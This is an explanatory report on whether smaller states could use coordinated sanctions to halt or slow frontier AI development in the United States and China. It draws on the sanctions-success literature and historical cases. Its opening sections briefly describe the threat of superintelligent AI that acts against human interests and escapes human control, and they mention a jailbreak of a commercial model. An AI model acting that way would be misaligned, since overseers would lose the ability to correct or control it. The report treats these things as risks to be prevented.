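# Could a Coalition of Smaller States Use Sanctions to Halt Frontier AI in the United States and China?

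## What is being proposed, and why would smaller states want it?

An economic sanction is a restriction on trade or finance that a government imposes, or threatens, to change another state's conduct. Governments have used sanctions against wars, coups and nuclear programmes. Since late 2025, a few writers on the risks of artificial intelligence have proposed a new use for them. States outside the United States and China would jointly restrict trade with both countries, perhaps eventually ending it altogether, until both stopped building ever more powerful AI. No group of states has tried this. Large economies usually impose sanctions on smaller ones, and this plan would do the reverse. It has some plausibility because a few smaller states, including Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, supply machines and parts for AI chip production that American and Chinese developers cannot easily get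 elsewhere.

### Terms

Western governments imposed a sanction on Russia in 2022 when they froze the reserves its central bank kept with them. An embargo is a complete ban on trade with a country, or on trade in one good, such as the ban on oil sales to the United States that Arab producers announced in 1973. An export control requires a government licence for certain goods or know-how to leave a country. In 2025 the US government required such a licence for sales to China of the H20, an AI chip from the American company Nvidia, and then reversed the decision. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites this episode as evidence that access to technology can vanish at short notice. The state or coalition that imposes a sanction, such as the Arab producers in 1973, is the sender, and a state it is imposed on, such as the United States in that case, is a target.

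In this report, the great powers are the United States and China, whose developers build frontier AI. Smaller states are all the others, from Kenya to rich industrial countries such as Japan and Germany. Much of the literature calls the stronger of them "middle powers". Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what that term means, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). Some define it by military and material strength, others by regional influence or behavior in international bodies. Writers on AI governance use it even more narrowly.

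Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the projects that build them. Superintelligence is AI that exceeds human ability in practically every important field. Nobody has publicly shown such a system, but several companies are trying to build one. Frontier AI and superintelligence both depend on compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI. This computing power comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres.

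### Who builds frontier AI

As of December 2026, American companies make the most capable models, led by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese developers follow close behind, often with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has its head office in London but is American-owned.

Money explains much of this. Brookings, citing Stanford University's AI Index, puts private American investment in AI at nearly $286 billion in 2025, compared with a reported $12.4 billion in China, though the Chinese figure excludes much state-directed investment. Five American companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together expect to spend more than $700 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, much of it for AI. The European Union responded in July 2026 by opening a tender for up to seven very large AI data centres. It is offering up to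 €10 billion of public money and hopes to attract at least €20 billion more from investors.

Model output is similarly concentrated in the United States and China. South Korea's science ministry counts 59 notable models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and eight from South Korea. The count doesn't measure quality, and Brookings judges the Korean models to be short of the best American and Chinese systems. Besides money, the two great powers have a large share of the world's top AI researchers and compute, as Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil (2026) point out in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. Money, researchers and compute each tend to attract the others. Even well-funded national projects elsewhere usually run on American hardware. Noetra, a Japanese effort with 44 corporate and institutional investors,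 plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which leaves it exposed to US export rules.

A smaller state that dislikes where frontier AI is going can't expect to outbuild the leaders. It can try to influence them or adapt to whatever they do.

### Fear of catastrophe

One reason to attempt the former is fear of superintelligence itself. A system that outthinks the people in charge of it and can improve itself or design its successors might act against human interests in ways that nobody notices in time or can undo. The damage would spread beyond the country that built the system, so smaller states such as Canada and Kenya would share the danger without any say over the project.

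In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports that the statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

On 30 November 2026 the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, raised the same worry before a parliamentary committee. He said AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement and called this a "dangerous tipping point", according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had briefed him. The Institute found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful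 systems, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Burnham had already turned down a stronger proposal. In September, more than 70 members of both Houses of Parliament, including 15 former ministers, asked him to support a bill that would ban the development and use of superintelligence in Britain. They also wanted him to assemble "a coalition of the willing" and seek an international agreement, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. A government can evidently share the lawmakers' fear without wanting a ban at home, and an embargo on its closest ally would be a much larger step.

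ControlAI, the campaign group that published the lawmakers' letter, also produced the sanctions proposal. Amadori, who works there and co-wrote the proposal, thinks superintelligence will kill everyone unless it is banned globally, and gives three reasons. Nobody knows how to build it safely. Even if somebody learned how, competition would push developers to cut corners. And if one country took the time to build it carefully, rival states would seize the project or attack before it was finished. The third reason matters most to countries that aren't building superintelligence, because it means that good engineering in California or Hangzhou would not be enough to keep them out of danger.

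How likely any of this is remains disputed, but whether sanctions begin depends on whether enough governments believe it strongly enough to accept the losses from acting on it.

### Fear of dependence

The other motive is concern about dependence on other countries' AI, which requires no belief in superintelligence. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, told 80,000 Hours, a non-profit with a podcast on global problems, that countries without frontier models will by default bear all the risk and get very little of the benefit. Brookings warns that a state could remain formally sovereign but lose practical control over the systems that its hospitals, industry and defence rely on.

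In June 2026 these countries saw that the US government could cut off foreign access to American AI models. Anthropic had just extended access to Mythos, its most capable model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, on 12 June, the US government sent the company an export control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own employees, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a more limited version for the public. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

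The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards on Fable 5. Its staff reviewed a demonstration and said the technique had found only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. According to Winter-Levy, the US government also stopped OpenAI from releasing its newest model, GPT-5.6, to the public. It later relented in both cases. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reported on 1 July that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls on Anthropic without ever explaining them to the company.

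The European Commission responded that such controls should not discriminate, according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). The interruption lasted less than three weeks, and nothing suggests that officials meant it as pressure on allies. But those allies were alarmed that a single letter, sent on a Friday afternoon without consultation, had removed a product their banks and ministries had begun to rely on.

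The two fears mostly point to different policies, so they do not give smaller states a double reason for sanctions. Someone who fears dependence usually wants more access to frontier AI, on safer terms, or a domestic substitute. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) makes the case for "sovereign AI" strategies, in which a country develops and deploys the technology in line with its own interests. Winter-Levy advises governments to find a chokepoint, a step in the supply chain that one or a few suppliers control and that buyers cannot soon replace, but he values it largely as insurance against losing access. Brookings opposes going even that far. It lists the chip-making machines, materials and memory that Europe, Japan and South Korea sell to American industry, but advises them not to use these as leverage because doing so would bring on the confrontation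 they hope to avoid. States that imposed an embargo to stop frontier AI would probably lose the access that those who fear dependence want to protect.

The sanctions proposal starts from an argument that joins the two fears. If superintelligence gave its owner a lasting and unbeatable advantage over every other state, those states would depend on the owner permanently, and stopping the project would be the only way to avoid this.

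### The proposal

Amadori, Alfour, Miotti and Behrens published their plan in late 2025. They had earlier modelled a race to superintelligence between the great powers and found three ways it could end. One side could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that nobody could resist it any longer; humans could lose control of the technology; or the side that was falling behind could attack while it still had the chance, leading to a major war. A smaller state can ally itself with one side and hope that side wins. Amadori et al. call this the "Vassal's Wager" and think it a poor bet even if that side does win, because an ally without superintelligence would have no recourse if its patron later chose to ignore its sovereignty.

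The proposed alternative is a binding treaty among middle powers that any state may join, including the great powers. Members would accept limits on dangerous AI research and verification that everyone observes them. Several groups have drafted such systems. This proposal adds a way to make unwilling states join one, without assuming that either great power cooperates at the start.

The coalition would put some pressure on states simply because they had not joined. It would control exports to them of hardware and software useful for AI, and restrict imports of their AI services. Together, these measures would deny American and Chinese AI companies paying customers as well as parts. The proposal cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent, which is fair up to a point, since members of that convention may not trade certain chemicals with states that have not joined.

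Further penalties would escalate as a state outside the treaty pursued more dangerous research, from stricter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, then full economic isolation. As a last step, the coalition would claim a right of self-defence, on the theory that the most dangerous AI research amounts to an armed attack, but this report focuses on the economic measures.

All members would escalate their sanctions together. The treaty would fix red lines in advance and attach a penalty to each, so a great power would know the consequence of crossing one. Acting together would also spread the retaliation. If the Netherlands alone stopped selling chip-making machines, it would bear all the American and Chinese retaliation, whereas under the treaty the two powers would have to target every member.

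The treaty would enter into force only when its signatories made up at least 20% of world GDP and at least 20% of world population. The European Union could not meet both thresholds alone, since it has only about 5% of the world's people. Until the treaty took effect, a state could sign without taking on its obligations. Each government would see how many others were willing, and none would have to provoke a great power while the group was still too weak to matter. Under the plan, membership should then keep growing, because each new member would make it more damaging to stay outside. The plan's largest hope is that one great power eventually decides to join and helps to isolate the other, which would then face nearly the whole world economy.

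The proposal may fail if the coalition forms too late, as its authors acknowledge. They think diplomacy and economic pressure may be enough if it forms early. Once a great power believes that superintelligence is within reach, however, it may accept enormous temporary losses for a chance at total victory, and even complete economic isolation could fail. A critic similarly objected that leaders who expect superintelligence in two to five years will accept the economic losses. One author called the objection reasonable, but answered that the harsher economic measures could still slow the great powers' programmes and allow time for other forms of deterrence. That is more modest than the treaty's stated aim of preventing superintelligence altogether.

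### Halting, slowing and changing frontier AI

Sanctions could affect frontier AI in three ways, and arguments for and against them often slide from one to another.

A halt means that nobody, in the United States, China or anywhere else, develops AI beyond an agreed level. The British bill would do this for one country. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group, sets out a worldwide version led by the United States and China. A halt has to cover both countries and last, because a single project that carries on can undo it. Both would also have to give up something they may regard as the key to their future security.

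Slowing means that the same developers reach the same point later. A plan described in Axios' *First look* (2026) calls for a "verified slowdown" in the United States and China, which would spread the development of superintelligence over many years, perhaps a decade. Its proponents fear that development might otherwise take one year. They hope for an agreement, but sanctions can slow a programme without changing anyone's mind. If a supplier withholds a part that a chip factory cannot replace for two years, the factory makes fewer chips in those two years. Whether that delay is worth an embargo depends on what people do with the time, and those who want a halt would consider a delay that achieves nothing else a failure.

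Some proposals would change the conditions under which frontier AI is developed but leave its pace the same, or nearly so. Burnham's "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to agree during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, is of this type. It would have developers keep their systems under human control, tell governments and the public about risks, report incidents quickly, let independent experts check their work and keep AI away from bad actors. The Prime Minister's Office attached no trade penalty to these terms. They are far less demanding than a halt, and a target could accept them all and still build superintelligence.

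## How often do sanctions work, and how is success counted?

In the most widely used count of economic sanctions, about a third succeeded. Its best-known critic reviewed the successes in an earlier edition and concluded that the true rate was below 5%. The figures differ mostly because the two sides define success differently, and especially because they disagree about how much credit sanctions deserve when the sender also uses force. Any estimate of whether an embargo over frontier AI would succeed depends on how those questions are answered.

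### Scoring a case

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) covers 174 cases that began between 1914 and 2000. It analyzes them as 204 observations because some cases had several targets, aims or phases.

They give each case two scores from 1 to 4. The first measures the policy result, from 1 if the sender failed to 4 if it got all or most of what it wanted. The second measures the contribution of sanctions, as opposed to war, diplomacy or the passage of time. A score of 1 means that sanctions made matters worse, 2 that they did little or nothing, 3 that they helped substantially and 4 that they decided the outcome. They count a case as a success if the product of the two scores is at least 9 out of 16, which requires at least 3 on both scales.

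South Africa shows how the scoring works. Apartheid ended in the early 1990s, so the policy result is 4. The authors count the sanctions against apartheid as two cases because different senders acted at different times. They judge that the United Nations measures, which began in 1962, did little by themselves, and give them a 2 for their contribution. Multiplying the two scores gives 8, a failure. The sanctions that the United States and the British Commonwealth added in 1985 get a 3, which gives 12, a success. The two verdicts differ because of one point in the contribution score, and the authors admit that such points involve a good deal of judgement. They rely heavily on earlier scholars' conclusions about each case.

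By this method, 70 of the 204 observations are successes, or 34%. Senders got at least part of what they wanted in 54% of cases, but the team attributes many of these outcomes mostly to something other than sanctions. Hufbauer, in *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed*, calls the team's standards "tolerant" because a sender need only achieve part of its aim. He also extended the count to 224 episodes through 2014, and the overall rate did not change.

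### Success by goal

On this account, a target gives way when defying the sender does it more harm than complying would. The harm from complying depends on the demand, so the study sorts its cases by what the sender wanted. The table gives the study's results for each kind of goal, and the results since 1970 from Hufbauer's longer list.

| Sender's goal | Successes, 1914–2000 | Successes, 1970–2014 |
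|---|---|---|
| Modest change of policy | 22 of 43 (51%) | 16 of 35 (46%) |
| Change of regime, including democratisation | 25 of 80 (31%) | 22 of 73 (30%) |
| Disrupting a minor military adventure | 4 of 19 (21%) | 0 of 10 |
| Impairing military potential | 9 of 29 (31%) | 7 of 23 (30%) |
| Other major change of policy | 10 of 33 (30%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| All goals | 70 of 204 (34%) | 53 of 161 (33%) |

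A modest change is one that threatens neither the government in power nor its military strength. In 1994, for example, Greece blocked European aid to Albania until Albania shortened the prison terms of some ethnic Greek leaders. Requiring American and Chinese developers to report accidents promptly might count as a modest change. Halting frontier AI would not, because both governments may think their security depends on developing it.

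The cases most similar to a demand to halt frontier AI are in the group that Hufbauer and colleagues call "impairing military potential." This group includes attempts to stop countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, and CoCom, the Western system of controls on technology exports to the Soviet bloc. CoCom scored 3 for its result and 2 for its contribution to that result, and the product, 6, counts as a failure. A government that saw frontier AI as a purely civilian industry would put the demand under "other major changes of policy," where the success rate is almost the same.

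Even 31% is too high a starting estimate for a coalition of smaller states. In seven of the nine successes, the sender backed its sanctions with covert action, military threats or open war. Three of those seven come from the two world wars, and others from the Falklands war and the campaign against Saddam Hussein's Iraq. The remaining two successes were against South Korea and Taiwan, allies that the United States pressed in the 1970s to abandon steps towards nuclear weapons. Across the whole group, senders used sanctions without that backing 15 times and succeeded only in those two cases, a rate of 13%. Smaller states could not realistically add military pressure to an embargo on the United States or China. They would also lack the usual economic advantage, since the sender's economy in the median case was about 105 times as large as the target's.

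### Pape's recount

Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, re-examined the 1990 edition of the count, which credited sanctions with success in 40 of 115 cases. He wanted to know whether governments could rely on sanctions instead of force. He counted a case as a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the sender's demands, the sender had threatened or imposed sanctions before the target changed its behaviour, and no other explanation for the change was more credible.

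Only five of the 40 passed. Pape attributed 18 of the others to force. In six of these, the target conceded nothing until an army defeated it, as when Indian troops conquered the state of Hyderabad in four days in 1948. In seven, he thought, a military threat produced the concession. For example, Hufbauer's team had credited American economic pressure with the British and French retreat from Suez in 1956, without mentioning that the Soviet Union had threatened both countries with nuclear attack. In the remaining five, a foreign-backed coup removed the government.

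Pape found no meaningful concession in eight more cases. In one, from 1963, the United States wanted Egypt to withdraw from Yemen and soften its anti-American rhetoric, but Egypt stayed in Yemen and toned down its rhetoric only briefly. He excluded six others because they were commercial disputes, mostly over compensation for property a government had seized. In the last three, he could not tell whether sanctions had worked, either because a military threat would have been enough by itself or because there was too little evidence.

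Most of the five cases that Pape still counted as successes involved small demands. The Soviet Union released six British prisoners in 1933. Canada decided in 1979 not to move its embassy in Israel to Jerusalem, and El Salvador agreed in 1987 not to free three men convicted of murdering Americans. After India partly closed its border with Nepal in 1989, Nepal gave up buying weapons from China. Only the fifth case, in which South Korea cancelled a plant to reprocess nuclear fuel, involved something like a demand about a strategic technology. Five successes out of 115 cases is a rate of about 4%, or 6% without the 30 entries that Pape thought were duplicates or not sanctions at all.

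His procedure could hardly have raised the success rate, because he checked the 40 successes for errors but did not search the failures for successes that Hufbauer's team had missed. He also gave sanctions no credit when force better explained the outcome, even if sanctions had weakened the target first. For instance, he attributed the end of white rule in Rhodesia in 1979 to guerrilla war, whereas Hufbauer's team thought sanctions had contributed substantially.

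Kimberly Ann Elliott, one of that team, replied that Pape had asked whether sanctions could achieve a goal by themselves, while she and her colleagues had asked whether sanctions helped. The 2007 edition, which she co-wrote, keeps that approach. It lowers two of the cases that Pape rejected, Tunisia in 1964 and Brazil in 1977, to a failing score of 6, but still counts Rhodesia, the Falklands and Taiwan as successes. It also warns leaders not to count on sanctions alone.

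David Baldwin, whose 1985 book *Economic Statecraft* did much to revive interest in sanctions, objected to judging them by their success rate. The book argued that a sender achieves at least something whenever it inflicts economic harm on a target that refuses its demands. Pape replied that sanctions could then never fail, so nobody could test whether they worked. Baldwin later made the stronger argument that a government cannot decide whether to use sanctions from their success rate alone, because it must also compare their costs and benefits with those of its other options. A government that expected superintelligence to kill its citizens, and saw no better way to prevent it, might reasonably try a policy that works one time in twenty, provided it was confident that the attempt would not make matters worse.

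Hufbauer's team and Pape disagree less about the cases most relevant to a demand to halt frontier AI than their overall success rates suggest. Among those cases, Hufbauer's team counts only South Korea and Taiwan as successes for sanctions not backed by force. Pape accepts South Korea, with some hesitation, but rejects Taiwan because it went on reprocessing nuclear fuel after promising to stop. That leaves one or two precedents, and South Korea and Taiwan were both allies of the sender.

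Neither count is a good guide to whether sanctions could slow frontier AI. Hufbauer and colleagues believe that withholding key components added years to the nuclear programmes of India, Pakistan, North Korea and Iran, yet they score these cases as failures because the programmes continued. Pape's definition of sanctions excludes "strategic embargoes", which deny a rival particular goods to hold back its capabilities. If a coalition delayed frontier AI by two years by cutting off a vital chip-making machine, Hufbauer and colleagues might therefore count the effort as a failure, and Pape might not count it at all.

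### Later datasets

Scholars have since assembled much larger collections of cases, partly to reduce the influence of a few famous disputes. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes the TIES dataset, which has 1,412 cases, including 567 threats that the sender never carried out. Nearly half of all the cases are trade disputes, which Pape would have excluded.

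The success rate in TIES ranges from 27% to 56%, depending on what counts as success and how cases without a known outcome are treated. The target gave in wholly or partly in 27% of cases. Including negotiated settlements, in which the sender usually concedes something too, raises the rate to 41%. Both figures count as failures 388 cases that were still under way or whose outcome the researchers could not establish. Excluding those cases raises the 41% rate to 56%.

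The success rate also depends on what counts as a single case. TIES has a separate entry for each target, even when the sender applies one policy to many countries. Of its 186 cases from 2000 to 2005 that did not concern trade, 71 are American threats meant to make members of the International Criminal Court exempt US citizens from prosecution. This one campaign, mostly against much weaker countries, makes up more than a third of that group. An average over such cases is weak evidence of whether an embargo on the United States would work.

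The Global Sanctions Database is larger still, with 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023 in its fourth release, described in *Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024). It records sanctions that governments decided to impose, and classifies their outcomes as total success, partial success, negotiated settlement or failure. Senders cited the defence of human rights in 455 cases. About 40% of these were still in force, about 40% had ended in total or partial success, 5% had ended in a settlement and 15% had failed. Human rights sanctions therefore succeeded at least partly in about 40% of all 455 cases, or about two thirds of those that had ended.

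These verdicts rest on public documents and announcements by the senders, who are in effect judging their own success. A government that has tired of a sanction has an obvious reason to say it worked. Felbermayr and colleagues advise caution when a sender declares success after many years, because its aims may have changed in the meantime. Even judged this generously, sanctions meant to change a specific policy failed more often than those with any other goal unrelated to security. A demand to stop building frontier AI could well belong in that category.

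EUSANCT, which Weber and Schneider introduced in 2022, is narrower, covering threats and sanctions by the European Union, the United Nations and the United States between 1989 and 2015. It is more useful for comparing those three senders than for judging a coalition of smaller states that has yet to form. The Global Sanctions Database incorporates the cases of Hufbauer's team, TIES and EUSANCT, so agreement among these collections is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent.

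### Threats and hard cases

The measured success rate of sanctions depends on whether threats are counted. A government that would rather comply than suffer a sanction can do so as soon as it is threatened, so the sanction is never imposed. The governments that do face sanctions are disproportionately those that have considered the harm and decided to accept it. Because of this effect, which researchers call selection, the threat of sanctions can have considerable power to coerce even if imposed sanctions have a low success rate.

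Threats have succeeded more often than imposed sanctions, though the difference is smaller than the theory might suggest. Hufbauer and colleagues have 11 cases in which the sender only threatened sanctions, and nine succeeded, including the one against South Korea. If settlements count as successes, 262 of the 576 successes in TIES came before the sender imposed anything. Threats alone succeeded in about 46% of cases, compared with about 37% for sanctions that took effect. However, trade disputes make up much of the data, and a target can often settle those by conceding little.

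Some targets do yield after sanctions are imposed. A government may doubt that a threat is serious, or expect the senders to quarrel, and change its mind once the sanctions begin to hurt. This would matter for a coalition that had never acted together. Under the treaty that Amadori and his co-authors propose, the United States and China would know the penalties in advance. If they refused anyway, they might have underestimated the coalition's resolve, and sanctions could still change their minds. But they might equally have believed the threat and decided that frontier AI was worth the penalties, in which case imposing them would be unlikely to work.

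The datasets also miss successes in which the threat of sanctions deters a country from ever breaking a rule. Some laws set automatic penalties for conduct such as testing a nuclear weapon. When a country already complies with such a law, Morgan and colleagues open a case only if it later breaks the rules. This is reasonable, because otherwise they would have to credit American law with deterring every state that never wanted a bomb. Even so, some states probably hold back because of the penalty. Hufbauer's team cites a 2007 study by Petrescu which found that sanctions against one party to a military conflict modestly reduced new conflicts over the next five years, including among other countries in a similar position. An AI treaty might likewise discourage a third country from starting its own race to superintelligence. The United States and China are already in that race, so the treaty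 would have to make them stop, which is harder than deterring a newcomer.

### What the reviews find

Researchers have studied sanctions statistically for forty years without agreeing on what makes them succeed. *A Meta-Analysis of Determinants of Success and Failure of Economic Sanctions* (Demena and van Bergeijk, 2025) pooled 334 estimates from 37 studies published between 1985 and 2018. It examined three factors: how much the two sides traded beforehand, how friendly they had been and how long the sanctions lasted. Even papers in leading journals contradicted one another on all three. The literature also had a modest to substantial publication bias. Striking results were more likely to be published than null ones, which exaggerates the effects.

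After correcting for that bias, Demena and van Bergeijk still found that sanctions work better when the sides had traded heavily, when relations had been good and when the episode was short. The size of each effect varied with the data, and studies that used TIES reported much smaller effects than those that used the list by Hufbauer's team, so the direction of the three effects is more certain than their size.

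Friendship and trade make sanctions by a coalition led by countries such as Japan and the Netherlands more likely to work on the United States than on China. Hufbauer's team counted success in 46% of sanctions cases between friends and 19% of those between adversaries. A friendly state has a wider relationship to protect and worries less that a concession will invite further demands. But a halt requires both great powers to stop, so success with the United States alone would not be enough.

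In the same count, successful sanctions lasted 4.4 years on average and failed ones 8.4. Sanctions end when they work, but failing ones can continue for years because no government wants to admit defeat. The difference therefore does not show that a coalition could improve its chances by setting an early deadline. It does suggest that a target still holding out after several years has probably found ways to adapt.

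Other supposed rules have weaker support. Hufbauer and colleagues report success in 47% of cases against democracies and 28% against autocracies, and Felbermayr and colleagues cite newer research that also finds democracies more likely to comply. Yet in the group of cases most similar to a halt on frontier AI, all six attempts against democracies failed, most of them over the nuclear programmes of India and Pakistan. A free press and competitive elections let opponents of a policy be heard, but that does not help the states imposing sanctions if voters support the policy. The evidence on whether sanctions work better when more states impose them is also mixed.

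Researchers disagree about whether sanctions that do more economic damage succeed more often. Excluding the extreme case of Iraq, Hufbauer's team found that successful sanctions cost the target an average of 3.3% of its national product, twice the figure for failures. Pape found no statistically significant link. Among the eight hardest-hit targets in his data, he counted one clear success, Nepal, and one doubtful case.

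Scholars agree more widely that heavy economic damage is not enough for sanctions to succeed. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, many economists expected sanctions to force it out within about a year. By Pape's figures, the embargo eventually cost Iraq nearly half its national product, but it took a war to drive its army from Kuwait. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, almost all scholars expected sanctions to do serious economic harm, but almost none expected them to make Russia withdraw, according to Felbermayr and colleagues.

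## Have sanctions changed what large states do?

Sanctions have occasionally made large states change course, mostly where conceding did them little harm. There are few cases, however. In Hufbauer and colleagues' 204 observations, the United States is a target only twice: in 1948, when the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin, and in 1973, when Arab states stopped selling it oil. China is a target five times, and all five attempts failed even though the sender had the larger economy each time.

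### The relative size of senders and targets

Hufbauer and colleagues compare the countries that impose sanctions (senders) with their targets by gross national product (GNP), a measure of a country's yearly income. The sender's GNP was larger than the target's in all but 16 cases. It was more than ten times as large in 80% of cases, and more than 100 times as large in half. The median ratio rose from 45 before 1985 to 453 in the last 15 years of the twentieth century, as governments became less willing to sanction countries with sizable economies.

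The 16 exceptions are the most relevant cases for a coalition of smaller states. The two economies were about equal in four of them, and the sender's was smaller in the other 12. Six of those 12 count as successes. Canada achieved two in 1977 by withholding uranium from Japan and the European Community until they accepted stricter nuclear safeguards. Arab oil producers account for two more. China got France to stop selling arms to Taiwan in the early 1990s, when the Chinese economy was less than half the size of the French one, and Turkey won a dispute with Italy in 1998 merely by threatening sanctions.

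Six successes in 12 cases is better than the overall record of about one in three, but a small country seldom sanctions a bigger one unless it has something the bigger one needs. Hufbauer and colleagues attribute some of these successes to control of strategic commodities or finance. Such control wasn't enough when the demand was harder to meet. In 1983 Australia stopped selling uranium to France to make it give up nuclear tests in the Pacific, but France went on testing. Canada had also withheld uranium six years earlier, but had asked only for assurances about how its customers would use it.

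### What lost trade costs a large economy

A coalition might hope to make frontier AI too expensive by damaging the whole American or Chinese economy. In *Economic Insecurity*, Bernstein, Meyer and colleagues (2025) used a century of trade records to estimate how much damage sanctions do. Most earlier studies recorded only whether a country was under sanctions. This team also measured how intense the sanctions were, by dividing the value of the trade they covered, as it stood the year before the sanctions, by the target's gross domestic product (GDP). For example, the 90% cut that the United States made to its quota for Nicaraguan sugar in 1983 affected trade worth about 1% of Nicaragua's GDP, while the full embargo of 1985 affected about 6.5%.

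They then compared countries whose sanctions had just begun or changed with countries that had been growing at a similar rate but had seen no such change. They left out targets that went to war within five years, to avoid mistaking war damage for the effect of sanctions.

On average, sanctions on trade worth 1% of the target's GDP cost it about 0.3 percentage points of GDP over five years and raised unemployment by 0.1 points. At that rate, the countries imposing sanctions would have to stop trade worth about 10% of the target's GDP, roughly a third of a typical rich country's total trade, to cause a loss of 2% or 3%.

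Some countries suffer far more than average. Bernstein and colleagues measure how concentrated a country's trade is by squaring each partner's share and adding the squares, so a country that trades equally with four partners scores 0.25. Countries that score below 0.25 seem to escape harm. In a country with highly concentrated trade, losing trade worth 1% of GDP lowers GDP by nearly 2%, although this estimate is imprecise. The same loss lowers GDP by about 1% in countries that depend heavily on exporting raw materials and other primary commodities. Most of the vulnerable countries are poor, but Canada and Mexico are also exposed because they sell so much to the United States.

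Trade in goods is worth a little under a fifth of GDP in the United States and about a third in China. If a coalition accounted for half of each country's trade and stopped all of it, the United States would lose about 2.7% of its GDP over five years and China about 5%, on the average estimate. By the fifth year, American output would be lower by somewhat more than the $700 billion that five American technology companies plan to invest in 2026. A government set on frontier AI might well accept that loss.

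These figures extrapolate well beyond the data, in which the median sanction covered trade worth only about 0.5% of the target's GDP. They may be too high, because diversified trade has protected other countries. They may be too low if the harm accelerates when a country loses many suppliers at once. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that the straight line they fit to their data would miss this. Financial sanctions did more damage, with losses of 5% to 10% over five years, but smaller states would struggle to shut the United States out of a financial system that runs largely on dollars.

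The method is least useful for a single irreplaceable input, because it weighs every good by its price. A chip factory that cannot get a vital machine loses everything it would have made with that machine, but the calculation includes only what the machine would have cost. The team also could not tell which goods were covered in 83% of partial sanctions, so they assumed that each of these affected a quarter of the trade between the two countries. Their estimate is good evidence that a coalition would find it hard to make the United States or China give way by impoverishing them, but it does not show whether the coalition could stall one industry.

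### Italy and Japan

The table shows the main cases with large targets. The figures come from Hufbauer and colleagues, who count a case as a success if it scores 9 or higher.

| Target | Demand | Sender's GNP as a multiple of target's | Cost to target, % of GNP | Score out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 1935–36 | Withdraw from Ethiopia | 6 | 1.7 | 2 |
| Japan, 1940–41 | End military expansion in Asia | 11 | 0.9 | 1 |
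| Britain, 1956 | Withdraw troops from Egypt | 7 | 0.3 | 12 |
| United States, 1973–74 | Change policy towards Israel | 0.04 | 0.2 | 9 |
| Netherlands, 1973–74 | Change policy towards Israel | 0.9 | 4.0 | 9 |
| Soviet Union, 1980–81 | Withdraw from Afghanistan | 2 | 0.04 | 2 |
| Soviet Union, 1981–82 | End support for repression in Poland | 2 | 0.03 | 1 |

Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935, and the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, tried to make it withdraw. Members restricted trade with Italy and stopped lending to it, but they kept selling it oil. They feared an oil embargo would harm their own economies and widen the war, according to Iacoviello (2025), in *International Economic Sanctions*. The United States, which had never joined the League, imposed no sanctions.

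The sanctions hurt Italy's economy. Its trade fell by $128 million in six months compared with the previous year, and the government had to devalue the currency and sell gold. But Italy had stockpiles and found substitutes for many imports. Its dictator, Benito Mussolini, also used the sanctions to rally the public, and citizens gave the state their gold wedding rings. Italy completed its conquest of Ethiopia in May 1936, and the League of Nations lifted the sanctions that summer.

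From 1940 the United States restricted exports of one strategic good after another to Japan, to press it to end its war in China and its advance into South-East Asia. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, it froze Japan's assets, which in practice ended oil sales. Britain and the Dutch East Indies followed. Japan had bought most of its oil from the United States, and its reserves would run out within about two years. Its leaders could either give up their conquests or seize new oil fields while they still had fuel. In December they attacked Pearl Harbor and began the campaign that captured the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies.

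Hufbauer and colleagues judge that the sanctions on Japan made matters worse. The war had other causes, and Japan might eventually have attacked without an embargo, but its shrinking oil reserves gave it a reason to act quickly. The same team estimates that the sanctions cost Japan only 0.9% of its GNP, about half the share that Italy lost. This figure understates the pressure on Japan, because its navy could not fight without oil.

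### Britain at Suez

Britain and France invaded Egypt with Israel in 1956, after the Egyptian government nationalised the Suez Canal. The United States wanted British and French troops out. Britain was short of the dollars it needed to support the pound, so the US government threatened to deny it credit from the International Monetary Fund and American banks. Britain agreed to a ceasefire within days, and its troops had left by Christmas.

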